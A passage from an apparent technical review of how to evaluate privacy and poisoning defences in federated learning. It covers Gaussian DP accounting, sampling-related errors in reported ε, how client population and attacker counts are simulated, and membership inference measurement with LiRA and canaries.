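Gomez and colleagues propose replacing the pair with one number, the μ of Gaussian DP. Training is μ-GDP if telling whether someone's data went into it is at least as hard as telling, from a single draw, whether a number came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1. It is the same μ as in the table of five values, where the shift of one client's update took the place of the distance between the means. The best possible attack then has

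TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ)

At an FPR of 0.1%, Φ⁻¹(0.001) is −3.09. For μ = 1 the TPR is Φ(−2.09) ≈ 1.8%, and for μ = 2 it is Φ(−1.09) ≈ 13.8%. The pair that corresponds to each μ is much less informative:

| μ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Highest TPR at FPR 0.1%, from the pair | Highest TPR at FPR 0.1%, from μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 4.4 | 8% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 10.0 | nearly 100% | 13.8% |

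The pair and μ nearly agree in the first row, but by the last row the pair no longer limits the attack. This explains why many DP models withstand attacks that their ε seems to allow.

To get μ for a real training run, the accountant computes the trade-off curve, and a short program finds the smallest μ whose Gaussian curve never indicates more privacy than the real one, so the result is always a valid guarantee. Gomez and colleagues measure how closely it fits with the Δ-divergence between the two curves. If the divergence is below 0.01, μ overstates the largest possible gap between TPR and FPR by at most two percentage points. As a rule of thumb, they find that DP-SGD fits this well with noise of at least 2C and at least 400 steps. The CIFAR-10 run has μ = 1.57 with a divergence of about 0.001, and the formula gives a maximum TPR of Φ(−1.28 + 1.57) ≈ 61% at an FPR of 10%, which matches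 the full analysis. If all clients take part in every round and the noise is Gaussian, as in many cross-silo systems, the fit is exact for any number of rounds.

Earlier papers computed μ with an approximation that holds only for very long training, so their results could make training look more private than it was. Critics have treated this as a flaw in Gaussian DP itself, but the new procedure rounds so that any error overstates the privacy loss. Critics also object that μ has to be reported with the quality of its fit, just as ε has to be reported with δ. Gomez and colleagues reply that any two values of μ are comparable whatever the fit, whereas two values of ε are comparable only at the same δ.

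A more serious problem is that μ suits some kinds of noise much better than others. Randomised response, in which a client sometimes sends a random answer in place of the true one, satisfies plain ε-DP. With ε = 1, this guarantee limits the TPR to 0.27% at an FPR of 0.1%. The smallest valid μ is 1.23, which permits a TPR of 3.2%, about twelve times the actual limit. Matching methods on μ would therefore force a local scheme based on randomised response to add far more noise than it needs. A method with a proof for only a single (ε, δ) pair may have no finite μ. Terada and colleagues found that converting Laplace and Gaussian noise of equal variance to μ, or to single (ε, δ) pairs, can rank them in the wrong order at a given FPR.

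Their own alternative, an ε that is exact at a chosen FPR, avoids this, but the ranking may depend on the FPR, and Kaissis and colleagues warn that researchers could pick whichever one makes their result look best. On balance, μ is the better number for comparing DP-SGD or DP-FedAvg variants with Gaussian noise. When the defences use different kinds of noise, the evaluator should compare their trade-off curves at FPRs fixed before anyone has seen the results.

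### The accountant and the Gaussian formula

Privacy accountants differ in how tightly they bound ε. The moments accountant that Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016, and the Rényi DP methods that grew out of it, compute an upper bound that may be well above the true ε. Newer accountants track the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of how much more likely an output is with one person's data than without it. They compute the distribution of this loss for one round and combine the rounds numerically, almost without error. A paper that copies a baseline's ε from 2017 and computes its own with a current accountant gains an advantage unrelated to either algorithm. The evaluator should recompute every ε with the same software.

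The mismatch can also disadvantage the new method. *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* compares a new distributed method with central Gaussian noise. The new method had only a generic bound for the effect of sampling, while the baseline had a precise one. The comparison therefore understated the new method's performance, which was still good.

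Numerical accountants can be wrong too. *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* (Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues, 2024) shows that some rely on the assumption that the two datasets easiest to tell apart after one step are still the easiest after many. This can fail with Laplace noise and with a form of randomised response. Computing the budget separately for adding and for removing a person, then reporting the larger result, avoids the error, and Google's DP library does this. Lebeda and colleagues found no counterexample for Gaussian noise and conjecture that none exists.

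A cruder error involves the textbook formula for Gaussian noise,

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

where σ is the noise in units of C. Its proof covers only ε below 1. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2019) proves that for any δ the formula fails once ε is large enough, and lists a dozen papers that used it where it doesn't hold. The exact formula shows how large the errors are for one release at δ = 10⁻⁵. A researcher who asks for ε = 10 gets 10.4, which hardly matters. One who asks for 20 gets about 25, and one who asks for 100 gets about 300.

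For ε below 1, the textbook formula instead adds too much noise. At ε = 1 it adds 30% more than necessary, so the model's actual ε is about 0.75. A baseline that uses this formula will therefore look less accurate than it should at small ε and more accurate than it should at large ε. Schemes with local noise are the most likely to look too accurate, because they often need a large ε to learn anything.

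### Shuffled batches reported as Poisson samples

DP-SGD gets much of its privacy from the attacker's uncertainty about which records are in which batch. Most accountants assume Poisson sampling, in which every record joins every batch independently with probability q, so batch sizes vary. Programmers prefer batches of equal size, so they may draw a random batch of fixed size at each step, or shuffle the dataset and cut it into consecutive batches, which is the usual method in deep learning. Many then enter q into the accountant as if they had used Poisson sampling.

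In federated learning, this affects both a hospital that runs DP-SGD on its own records and a server that picks exactly 100 clients per round but reports a client-level ε computed for Poisson sampling.

With fixed-size batches, a record that enters a batch replaces another. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, the sum changes by 2C instead of C. Lebeda and colleagues prove that this requires exactly twice the noise under add-or-remove. For σ = 0.8, q = 0.001, 10,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁶, Poisson sampling gives ε = 0.96 and fixed-size sampling gives ε = 15.26. The difference is this large because ε rises steeply once σ falls below a threshold, which is a little under 1 for Poisson sampling and a little under 2 for fixed-size batches. The value σ = 0.8 is above the first threshold and below the second.

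Shuffling is harder to analyse because the batches depend on each other. A record in batch 3 cannot also be in batch 4 of the same pass (*Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, 2026). In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on ε for shuffled training over several passes, under the zero-out relation. One bound applies when the program shuffles the data once and reuses the same batches in every pass. For the last example's settings, which amount to ten passes of 1,000 batches, that bound is about 26.

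A record then sits in the same batch all ten times. Its total shift is √10/0.8 ≈ 4 standard deviations of the noise, and the other 999 batches do almost nothing to hide it, because noise alone rarely produces the extreme values that reveal the record. An ε of 26 is about what the same run would have without shuffling. So the same σ gives an ε of 0.96, 15.26 or at least 26, depending on a line of code that papers rarely mention.

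These figures describe the worst case, in which all the other records push the model in the opposite direction from the record under attack, and the attacker sees the model after every step. In federated learning the server sees the model after every round, but not after each local step. Audits would have to measure how much of the gap real attacks can exploit. The gap is specific to low noise, and it reverses at large ε.

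Chua and colleagues tested how this affects accuracy on the Criteo dataset, which has about 46 million online advertising records, using models that predict clicks. At the same noise, shuffled and Poisson training performed similarly. They then gave shuffled training the extra noise required by their lower bound, which may still be too little. With ε = 5 and δ = 2.7 × 10⁻⁸, it did worse than Poisson training. When they varied ε from 1 to 256, shuffled training did worse at small values and slightly better at large ones. A paper that shuffles but uses Poisson accounting therefore reports the accuracy of shuffled training with the ε of Poisson training.

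Programmers avoid Poisson sampling mainly because of memory. In *Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent with Fixed-Size Minibatches*, Birrell, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2024) measured GPU memory use that varied between 8 and 23 gigabytes during a run with Poisson sampling and stayed at 15 with fixed batches. Chua and colleagues avoid this problem by capping the batch size, filling smaller batches with dummy records of zero weight, and adding the small probability of hitting the cap to δ. An evaluator who can't do this should use an accountant for the sampling that the code performs. That may be impossible for shuffling, because almost all work on tight accounting covers Poisson sampling, according to *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026).

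### Checking a published ε

Xia, Jahani-Nezhad and Bitar (2025), in *FED-DPROC*, combine DP, robust aggregation and compression in a federated method. Each of 15 users draws fixed-size batches from their own data, clips each record's gradient and adds Gaussian noise, so the guarantee is at record level. The researchers computed the budget with Opacus, a widely used DP library whose accountant assumes Poisson sampling. They acknowledge the mismatch and call the resulting ε conservative because, they say, Poisson sampling has the looser bound. They report ε = 4.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵ for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images.

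Birrell and colleagues found the opposite. Under add-or-remove, Poisson sampling gives about half the ε of fixed-size batches at the same noise. Under replacement, its ε is only slightly lower. So the stated reason is wrong under either neighbouring relation.

However, with a noise multiplier of 1, Xia and colleagues add noise of 2C to the sum, while Opacus assumes noise of C. A rough calculation supports this reading. With 60,000 training images, each user holds 4,000 on average, so a batch of 60 gives a sampling rate of q = 0.015. Over 2,000 steps, Poisson sampling with a noise multiplier of 1 gives ε ≈ 4.6, close to the published 4.5.

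Under add-or-remove, the two discrepancies cancel. A record can move the sum twice as far as Opacus assumes, and the noise is also twice as large, so 4.5 is right but has no margin. The paper's definition of DP, though, compares two datasets of the same size that differ in one record, which is replacement. The formulas in Birrell and colleagues give the leading term of the Rényi cost per step, the quantity that this type of accountant adds up, at order α:

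- Opacus, as used: ½ q²α (e¹ − 1) ≈ 0.86 q²α
- Fixed-size batches with noise 2C, under replacement: q²α (e¹ − e^0.5) ≈ 1.07 q²α

The true privacy loss is about 25% higher. Since ε grows roughly with the square root of this loss, the true ε is around 5. This estimate ignores smaller terms, but it is enough to show that 4.5 is not a conservative upper bound for the guarantee as the paper defines it.

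The error is small and wouldn't change the paper's conclusions about robustness. The same argument would cause a much larger error in a system that added noise of C, because under add-or-remove the leading term of the privacy loss per step would be about thirty times what Opacus assumes. Birrell and colleagues have published an accountant for fixed-size batches that handles replacement, so getting a correct ε for this system would take one more calculation and no retraining.

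## Setting how many clients exist, take part and are malicious

The total number of clients N, the sampling rate q and the malicious share describe the client population. Each can change a defence's results even when the defence stays the same, but papers often state only one of them. Computing a client-level ε with a privacy accountant requires q, which depends on N. Most experiments simulate the clients, so the evaluator chooses N.

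### Why a larger population lowers ε

Suppose a server trains for 1,000 rounds with 100 clients in each round. It clips every update to length C and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to the sum, with σ = 1. If only 100 clients exist, every client takes part in every round. If 10,000 exist and the server picks at random, each client takes part in about ten rounds, and an attacker who sees only the models doesn't know which ones. This uncertainty improves privacy, an effect researchers call "amplification by sampling".

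The gain for one round follows from the definition of DP. Let P₀ be the probability of some result when a given client stays out, and P₁ the probability when it takes part. If the round is (ε, δ)-DP, then P₁ ≤ e^ε · P₀ + δ. With sampling, the client takes part only with probability q, so the result has probability

(1 − q)P₀ + qP₁ ≤ (1 + q(e^ε − 1))P₀ + qδ

The sampled round therefore has a budget of ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)) and δ′ = qδ. Sampling helps most when each round is already fairly private. With q = 0.01, it reduces ε from 1 to 0.017, but only from 8 to 3.4.

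Over many rounds with a small q, the whole run behaves roughly like one release of Gaussian noise with

μ ≈ q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1))

where T is the number of rounds. Each round gives the attacker a clue of size q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1), and the clues add up. For σ = 1 and 1,000 rounds, the square root is about 41. Without sampling, the exact value is μ = √T/σ ≈ 31.6, which fills the first row below.

| Clients in total | Clients per round | q | μ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
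|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 31.6 | over 600 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 26 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 1.6 |

Every row has the same noise and the same number of updates in each average. If the clients hold similar data, the accuracy will be about the same too. The defence goes from useless to acceptable only because the evaluator assumed more clients.

The formula understates ε, because it is exact only in the limit of very many rounds. McMahan and colleagues published accountant values for the same noise in their work on private language models. For 1,000 rounds at q = 0.01 and δ ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, their accountant gives 3.06, while the formula gives about 1.95. For 100 clients per round out of 100,000, at δ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶, the accountant gives 1.07 and the formula about 0.14. Their moments accountant tends to overstate ε, so the true values probably lie in between. The formula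 is useful for seeing how the settings interact, but an evaluator should report the ε from a numerical accountant.

McMahan and colleagues report an ε of 4.6 for their 763,430 users, and also an ε of 1.2 at the same accuracy for a hypothetical population of 100 million. They calculated the second figure by entering the larger population into the accountant, without training on that many users, and they said so. This is a legitimate way to show how the method scales, but a later paper that copied the 1.2 into its own table as a baseline result would be comparing a trained model with a calculation.

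Holding q equal doesn't solve the problem either, since accuracy depends on the number of clients per round. The server divides the noisy sum by that number, so more clients mean less noise in the average. McMahan and colleagues calculated that with 100 users per round and a clipping length of 20, noise at σ = 1 has a standard deviation of 20/100 = 0.2 on every weight, which destroyed the model's accuracy. With a clipping length of 15, it is 0.012 for 1,250 users and 0.003 for 5,000, which does almost no harm. At q = 0.01, a method tested with a million clients averages 10,000 updates per round, and one tested with 10,000 clients averages 100. Their ε is the same, but the noise in the first average is 100 times smaller. The evaluator has to fix both N and the number of clients per round.

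### Who knows which clients took part

Amplification works only against an attacker who doesn't know who took part. The server's operator normally knows, because the server chooses the clients or at least receives their messages. In *Privacy Amplification via Random Participation in Federated Learning* (Hasırcıoğlu and Gündüz, 2022), each client decides by a private coin flip whether to join a round. The paper still assumes a trusted server, because hiding the participants from it is difficult without another trusted party. It also assumes that outsiders cannot see which clients are communicating.

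Many papers claim the amplification anyway. *Optimal Client Sampling in Federated Learning with Client-level Heterogeneous Differential Privacy* (Xu, Hu and Kotevska, 2025) treats the server as honest-but-curious and protects individual updates with secure aggregation. Its theorem sets the required noise variance proportional to q²T, so a client group sampled at 1% needs a hundredth of the variance of a group sampled at 10%. But the server draws the sample, so it knows which clients took part even though secure aggregation hides their individual updates.

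In the example with 10,000 clients, a typical client takes part in ten of the 1,000 rounds. Its guarantee against an outsider who doesn't know which ten is μ ≈ 0.41, or ε ≈ 1.6. Under distributed DP, a server operator who knows which ten can ignore the other 990, so the guarantee against the operator is only μ = √10 ≈ 3.16, or ε ≈ 17.9. Clients that by chance take part more often have an even higher ε against the operator. If a paper uses sampling in its accounting and also claims protection against the server, the evaluator should recompute ε without amplification.

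### When the server can't sample at will

Even a trusted server may be unable to sample as the theory requires. It can pick only from the available phones, a group that changes with the time of day and differs from the whole population. Nobody knows each phone's true probability of taking part, so nobody can set q correctly. Bienstock, Kumar and Polychroniadou (2025) conclude in *DMM* that amplification by sampling or shuffling needs assumptions that often don't suit federated learning in practice.

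The main alternative is correlated noise, which *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) explains at length. The current model is the starting model plus the sum of all updates so far, so it contains the running total of the noise. If each round adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the total after 1,000 rounds has a standard deviation of √1000 ≈ 31.6.

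Suppose the server draws fresh noise zₜ in each round but adds zₜ − 0.9zₜ₋₁, which cancels nine tenths of the previous round's noise. The total after 1,000 rounds is z₁₀₀₀ + 0.1(z₁ + … + z₉₉₉), with a standard deviation of about 3.3. The cancellation weakens privacy, because an attacker can use later models to help work out the earlier noise. To give a client who takes part once the same guarantee as before, the server has to draw noise 1/√(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 2.3 times as large. The total then has a standard deviation of 7.6, about a quarter of the 31.6 without cancellation.

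The noise has to be larger when one client's rounds are close together. It has to be 3.2 times as large for a client who takes part in two widely separated rounds, and 4.5 times as large if the two rounds are consecutive. These methods therefore require a minimum separation of b rounds between one client's participations. A phone can enforce this by refusing to join again too soon, and the proof doesn't require random sampling.

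The population size still matters because it limits b. With 100 clients per round out of 10,000, b can be at most 100, or the server will run out of eligible clients. At b = 100, each client joins at most ten of the 1,000 rounds. To match the μ of 0.41 that the formula gives for random sampling, this simple cancellation pattern would need a total noise of about 58, compared with 31.6 for perfectly random sampling and independent noise. More elaborate patterns need less. In return for the extra noise, the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows who took part and when.

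Correlated noise at first worked only under central DP, where one server draws all the noise and can cancel it later. Under distributed DP the clients add the noise, and a client may be gone by the round in which its noise should be cancelled. Bienstock and colleagues have each group of clients pass its noise to the next group as secret shares, which reveal nothing individually. In their tests on text from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, next-word accuracy was 5 to 6 percentage points higher than with the best earlier distributed method at the same ε. With 64 clients per round, one version of their method added about 25 MB of communication per client and round, and the other added 4.7 GB.

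If a table gives ε = 2 both for a method that assumes random sampling and for one that uses minimum separation, the second result is stronger. The evaluator can show this by reporting two values for the first method, one with amplification and one without. The neighbouring relation may also differ. Bienstock and colleagues compare runs in which one client's data change but its rounds stay the same, whereas sampling-based accounting usually compares runs with and without the client.

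### Attackers on a schedule

In tests of poisoning defences, N, q and the malicious share determine how many attackers are in a given round. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) describes two common ways to simulate this. With a fixed pool, the attacker controls a set share of all clients, and they take part only when the server selects them. With a fixed frequency, one attacker appears in every f-th round. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) matches the two by setting f to one divided by the average number of attackers per round. If 1% of clients are malicious and the server draws ten clients per round, there are 0.1 attackers per round on average, so f is 10.

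A fixed schedule and random draws from a large population select attackers equally often on average, but random draws space them unevenly. About one in twenty gaps between attackers lasts longer than 30 rounds, during which honest updates can erase a backdoor. In other rounds, two attackers are selected together. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) acknowledges that real draws don't follow a schedule, but defends the fixed frequency because it reduces variance and makes methods easier to compare. That reasoning is fair only while attackers are so rare that two are almost never selected in the same round.

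Some experiments go further and put every attacker into every round of the attack. In a distributed backdoor attack, each malicious client plants one piece of the trigger. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of these attacks, the original image experiments included every attacker in each attack round, while most later work samples clients at random. If four clients out of 100 each hold a piece and the server draws ten clients at random per round, all four are drawn together with probability (10 × 9 × 8 × 7)/(100 × 99 × 98 × 97), or about once in 19,000 rounds. An attack that depends on all four taking part in the same round will therefore look far stronger when they are forced into it than under random sampling, and a defence that stops it may be addressing a situation that rarely occurs.

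### What a random draw does to a defence

A fixed number of attackers can also flatter the defence. Take a common setup with 100 clients, of whom 20 are malicious, and a server that draws ten per round. On average two of the ten are malicious, so a designer might set the trimmed mean to remove the two highest and two lowest values of each weight. The actual number follows the hypergeometric distribution, the one for drawing cards from a deck without putting them back:

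| Malicious clients among the ten | Share of rounds | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 68% | the trimmed mean can remove them all |
| 3 | 21% | one malicious value can survive the trimming |
| 4 | 8% | also too many for Krum's proof |
| 5 or more | 2.5% | at least half the round is malicious |

In 32% of rounds, then, more attackers take part than the trimmed mean can remove. If three collude and send the same extreme value, the server removes two copies and averages the third with five other values. That value can be as large as the attackers like, so they can move the weight anywhere, as they could with a plain mean. They need only one such round, and the chance of getting one within the first ten is 98%. A test that places exactly two attackers in each round never includes this case, so the trimmed mean will look safe.

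*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) analyses this problem for robust aggregation in general. If the server draws few clients, some rounds will probably have a malicious majority and training may not converge, so the paper derives a condition on how many clients the server must draw. Larger rounds make a malicious majority less likely. If the server draws 50 clients out of 500, of whom 100 are malicious, at least half the round is malicious only about once in two million rounds. But a trimmed mean that removes ten values at each end still removes too few in about 42% of rounds, because ten is only the average number of malicious clients per round. The rule needs a margin above the average, which lowers accuracy because the server then discards more honest updates. If one defence has such a margin and another doesn't, the comparison partly measures the effect of the margin.

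Client sampling affects a robust aggregation rule much less when attackers are rare. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) found in *Back to the Drawing Board* that, with 1% of clients malicious, the number of clients per round had no noticeable effect except when attackers sent manipulated updates to a server using the plain mean.

Drawing clients at random makes results noisy, so luck can decide a ranking. *SoK* points out that exposure depends on the actual sequence of malicious updates, not on the attacker's share. The evaluator can therefore draw the clients for every round in advance and use the same sequence for all defences, so that each faces the same attackers in the same rounds. Repeating the comparison with several sequences shows how much the ranking depends on the draw.

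### Two calculations that need a second look

Chen, Zhao and colleagues argue in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) that fixed participation exaggerates the danger of poisoning. They support this with two calculations for 100 clients, ten of which take part in each round. The general argument is right, but both calculations make the attacker look weaker than necessary.

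They calculate that an attacker who wants at least four malicious clients in a round with 99% probability must control 71 of the 100. That is correct if the ten draws are independent, but a server doesn't draw the same client twice in one round, which lowers the answer to 69. The bigger problem is the 99% target, because an attacker doesn't need four malicious clients in nearly every round. With 20 malicious clients, four or more are drawn in 11% of rounds, or about 110 times in 1,000 rounds.

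The other calculation is for an attack that lasts five rounds in a row. Chen and colleagues put its probability at 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, and call it almost impossible. This is the probability that one particular client takes part in five particular rounds. An attacker with ten malicious clients can use whichever ones the server draws. The server draws at least one of them in a given round with probability 67%, and at least one in each of five given rounds with probability 0.67⁵ ≈ 13%. Over 1,000 rounds, the attacker can expect more than forty runs of at least five rounds that each include a malicious client. Whether that is enough depends on whether the attack needs the same client each time. Most poisoning attacks don't, because colluding clients can share information.

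For their own tests, Chen and colleagues recommend random sampling with 1% to 10% of clients malicious. This range is sensible for a simulation with 100 clients, but an attacker would find it much harder to control 100,000 of a million phones than 10 of 100 clients.

### How many devices an attacker could control

Shejwalkar and colleagues tried to work out realistic numbers in 2021, from surveys and discussions with people who knew production systems. Their ranges for untargeted poisoning were far from those in the literature of the time:

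| | Earlier papers | Range they considered realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Total clients | 50 to 100 | 1,000 to 10 billion cross-device, 2 to 100 cross-silo |
| Clients per round | all | a small fraction cross-device, all cross-silo |
| Malicious share, data poisoning | 20% to 50% | at most 0.1% |
| Malicious share, model poisoning | 20% to 50% | at most 0.01% |

The limit is lower for model poisoning because the attacker has to break into each device and replace the training software, not just feed it bad data. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimated about $25 per phone for an attacker who buys the hardware, plus the cost of modifying it, avoiding detection and keeping up with changes to the app. For an app with a billion installations, controlling 25% of clients would mean controlling 250 million phones. They argue that anyone with that much control could make more money from bank fraud or ransomware.

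The argument against 25% is convincing, but the upper limits are less so. Even 0.01% of a billion phones is 100,000 phones, or $2.5 million at $25 each. That is more than the 60,000 devices in 20% of a population of 300,000. An attacker's budget limits the number of devices they can control, so an evaluator should estimate that number and divide it by N to get the percentage. The estimates are also five years old, and costs may have changed.

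At these low shares, Shejwalkar and colleagues found that even the plain mean reached high accuracy, because in many rounds the server drew no attacker. However, they measured the damage by the highest accuracy in any round. In their largest population of 34,000 clients, a share of 0.01% is three or four malicious clients, and a server that draws 50 clients per round draws one of them about once in 200 rounds. A single update of enormous size then ruins the model, as they note, but the accuracy from before that round still counts. The result therefore shows that a server with test data could recognise and keep a good earlier copy of the model, but not that the plain mean withstands the attack. They also report different damage on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, in the introduction (ten points) and in the detailed results (about two).

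### The StackOverflow experiment

Khan and colleagues tested the plain mean on a larger scale. They used the StackOverflow dataset, in which each of the 342,477 users is a client, and trained a next-word model for 1,500 rounds with 50 clients per round. The Stat-Opt attack, which pushes the model in the opposite direction to the honest updates, did serious damage when the customary 20% of clients were malicious. But 20% of roughly 300,000 clients is 60,000 devices, which Khan and colleagues consider impractical.

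As they lowered the share, the damage shrank and then disappeared. They give the threshold as 5% in one sentence and 2% in another, so the safe reading is that the plain mean was unaffected below 2%. Only 24% of the 50 defence papers they surveyed used a cross-device setting, and this effect could not have appeared in the rest.

The experiment is good evidence that the customary 20% can create the problem a defence is meant to solve, but weaker evidence that the plain mean is safe. With 50 clients per round, at least one attacker is present in 64% of rounds if 2% of clients are malicious, and in 92% if 5% are. One attacker is enough to ruin a plain mean, so attacks that did no harm at these rates were probably too weak. The server's optimiser may also have protected the model. Khan and colleagues used Adam, which divides each step by the typical size of recent updates, so one enormous update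 moves the weights only a little. They also point out that Shejwalkar and colleagues had measured some damage on three other datasets even with 0.01% of clients malicious.

A cross-device comparison should therefore include the undefended plain mean, with the same optimiser, at every share of malicious clients it tests. If the plain mean does as well as the defences at 0.1%, the comparison shows no benefit from them at that share. Raising the share until each defence fails is still useful, because it shows how much margin each one has if the attacker controls more clients than estimated.

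### High shares in cross-silo training

High malicious shares can still be realistic in cross-silo training. If five hospitals train a model and an attacker breaks into one, the malicious share is 20%, the smallest possible above zero. If two collude, it is 40%. All five take part in every round, so it is correct to simulate a fixed number of attackers per round.

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning impractical in cross-silo training, because the participants are companies with contracts and professionally maintained software, and an attacker would have to remain inside one for a long time. They tested only data poisoning in this setting and found it completely ineffective, even against the plain mean. Khan and colleagues agree that large-scale tests matter but don't dismiss small ones, because cross-silo training is widely used.

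I think contracts are a reason to expect fewer attacks, but the test should still include them. Several hospitals may use the same software supplier, so one break-in could affect more than one of them. A participant may also have something to gain from an attack, such as a bank that competes with the others. A faulty data pipeline at one hospital can also send updates as bad as an attacker's without any breach of contract. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that deliberately and accidentally corrupted updates look the same to the server.

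A cross-silo evaluation should therefore test one malicious participant, then two, and so on up to the number the defence is supposed to withstand, instead of choosing a percentage. With five participants, Krum's condition 2f + 2 < n allows only one malicious participant, and with four it allows none.

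## Testing whether a model reveals who was in its training data

Once the evaluator has fixed the clients, the attackers and any privacy budget, they can test the trained models. An empirical defence has no ε, so the only way to measure its privacy is to attack the model. Evaluators usually use membership inference, which tries to tell whether a record was in the training data, because it succeeds on less leakage than most other attacks. An attacker who can rebuild a record from a model also learns that the record was in the training data. The result depends as much on how the evaluator scores the attack and which records it targets as on how strong the attack is.

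### How LiRA works

Early membership attacks compared the model's loss on a record with one threshold for all records and guessed "member" if the loss was low. This works badly because some records are easy. A clear photo of a horse has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues published in 2022, judges each record by its own standard. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, describe these steps:

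1. The attacker gathers data similar to the victim's, draws many random training sets from them and trains a model on each. These are the shadow models. Some train with the target record x and some without it.
2. The attacker computes a score for x on every shadow model, usually based on the model's confidence in x's label.
3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the scores from the models trained with x (mean μ_in, standard deviation σ_in) and another to the scores from the models trained without it (μ_out, σ_out).
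4. The attacker computes the score s of x on the victim's model and divides the height of the first curve at s by the height of the second:

Λ = N(s; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(s; μ_out, σ²_out)

A large Λ means that x was probably in the training data. Suppose an unusual photo's scores have a mean of 4 when the photo is in the training data and 1 when it isn't, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If the victim's model gives a score of 3.5, Λ = e^(−0.125) / e^(−3.125) = e³ ≈ 20. For an easy photo with means of 6 and 5.8 and the same standard deviation, a score of 6 gives Λ ≈ 1.02, which reveals almost nothing. A single score threshold for all records would have flagged the easy photo first because its score is higher.

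### Why accuracy misleads

Early papers reported an attack's accuracy, the share of correct guesses on equal numbers of members and non-members. Accuracy equals (TPR + 1 − FPR)/2, where TPR is the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate, so a false accusation counts the same as a missed member. Suppose attack A flags 100 of 1,000 members and none of 1,000 non-members, while attack B flags 600 members and 400 non-members. A's accuracy is 55% and B's is 60%. B scores higher, but 40% of its flags are wrong, whereas A exposes 100 people without a false accusation. In practice, members may also be rarer than in these tests. If one in 100 of the people an attacker checks was in the data, 98.5% of B's flags are wrong.

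Carlini and colleagues therefore proposed reporting the TPR at a low FPR, typically 0.1%. Attack A scores 10% on this measure. Attack B scores about 0.15%, because to reach an FPR of 0.1% the attacker can keep only one in 400 of its flags, chosen at random.

Another common average is the AUC, the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, which is 0.5 for pure guessing. The AUC and the TPR at low FPR can move in opposite directions. In *United We Defend*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had two of ten federated clients train with DP-SGD and attacked them by tracking each record's loss over the rounds. DP-SGD lowered the AUC from 0.65 to 0.54 but raised the TPR at 0.1% FPR from 10.5% to 15.6%. The AUC fell despite the higher TPR because the attack ranked the members it missed at that threshold slightly worse than chance. If only the AUC were reported, DP-SGD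 would look like a good defence against this attack, although it exposed more members with near certainty.

### The most exposed record

Aerni and colleagues argue that even the TPR at low FPR is an average, because it measures the share of members that an attack can identify. Someone whose own record leaks gains nothing from the safety of the others. They illustrate this with a deliberately useless defence called "name and shame". It outputs 1 if one particular person's record is in the training data and 0 if it isn't. For any attack on this defence, measured over a dataset D of members and non-members,

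TPR ≤ FPR + 1/|D|

For everyone else, the output contains no information, so the attacker can only guess and the TPR equals the FPR. The exposed person is one of |D|/2 members and is a member in only half of the possible splits, so they add 1/|D| to the TPR on average. With 50,000 records, the TPR at 0.1% FPR is at most 0.102%, nearly the same as guessing. Adding more records makes the defence look better, although that person is still fully exposed.

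Real records differ in the same way, if less drastically. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 undefended models, each trained centrally on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They ran LiRA with 64 of these as shadow models and attacked the rest. Over all images, the TPR at 0.1% FPR was 4%. They also calculated the rate for each image separately across the attacked models, and for the most exposed image it was 99.9%. The most exposed images were mislabelled, ambiguous or atypical, such as people labelled "truck", a bird on a car or a boat on land.

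Measuring an FPR of 0.1% for a single record takes thousands of models, because well over 1,000 must be trained without the record to measure a rate of one false accusation in 1,000. Few evaluators can train that many for every defence. Aerni and colleagues therefore train only 64 models and attack 500 canaries, which are records planted to stand in for the most exposed ones. Each canary is in the training data of a random half of the models. Each model serves in turn as the victim, with the other 63 as shadow models. This gives 64 × 500 = 32,000 guesses, about 16,000 of them on non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to 16 false accusations.

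The measured TPR depends heavily on the choice of canaries. With 500 random images, it was again about 4%. With the 500 most exposed images it was 63%, because exposure falls off quickly after the first few. With 500 random images given wrong labels, it was close to the 99.9% for the single most exposed image. A model that never trained on a mislabelled image will usually predict the true class, so high confidence in the wrong label is strong evidence of memorisation. The canaries also have to be independent of each other, so that the model can't learn a pattern they share. Random wrong labels meet this condition, but 500 photos of boats on land would not, because the model would learn that boats can be on land and no single photo would stand out.

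### Five defences under adapted attacks

Aerni and colleagues then tested five empirical defences on centrally trained CIFAR-10 models with at least 88% test accuracy. For each defence, they first ran ordinary LiRA on a random sample of images, as earlier evaluations had done. Next, they used canaries chosen for that defence. Where LiRA didn't fit the defence, they also used an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of how the defence works. The self-supervised defence had two variants, SimCLR and MoCo.

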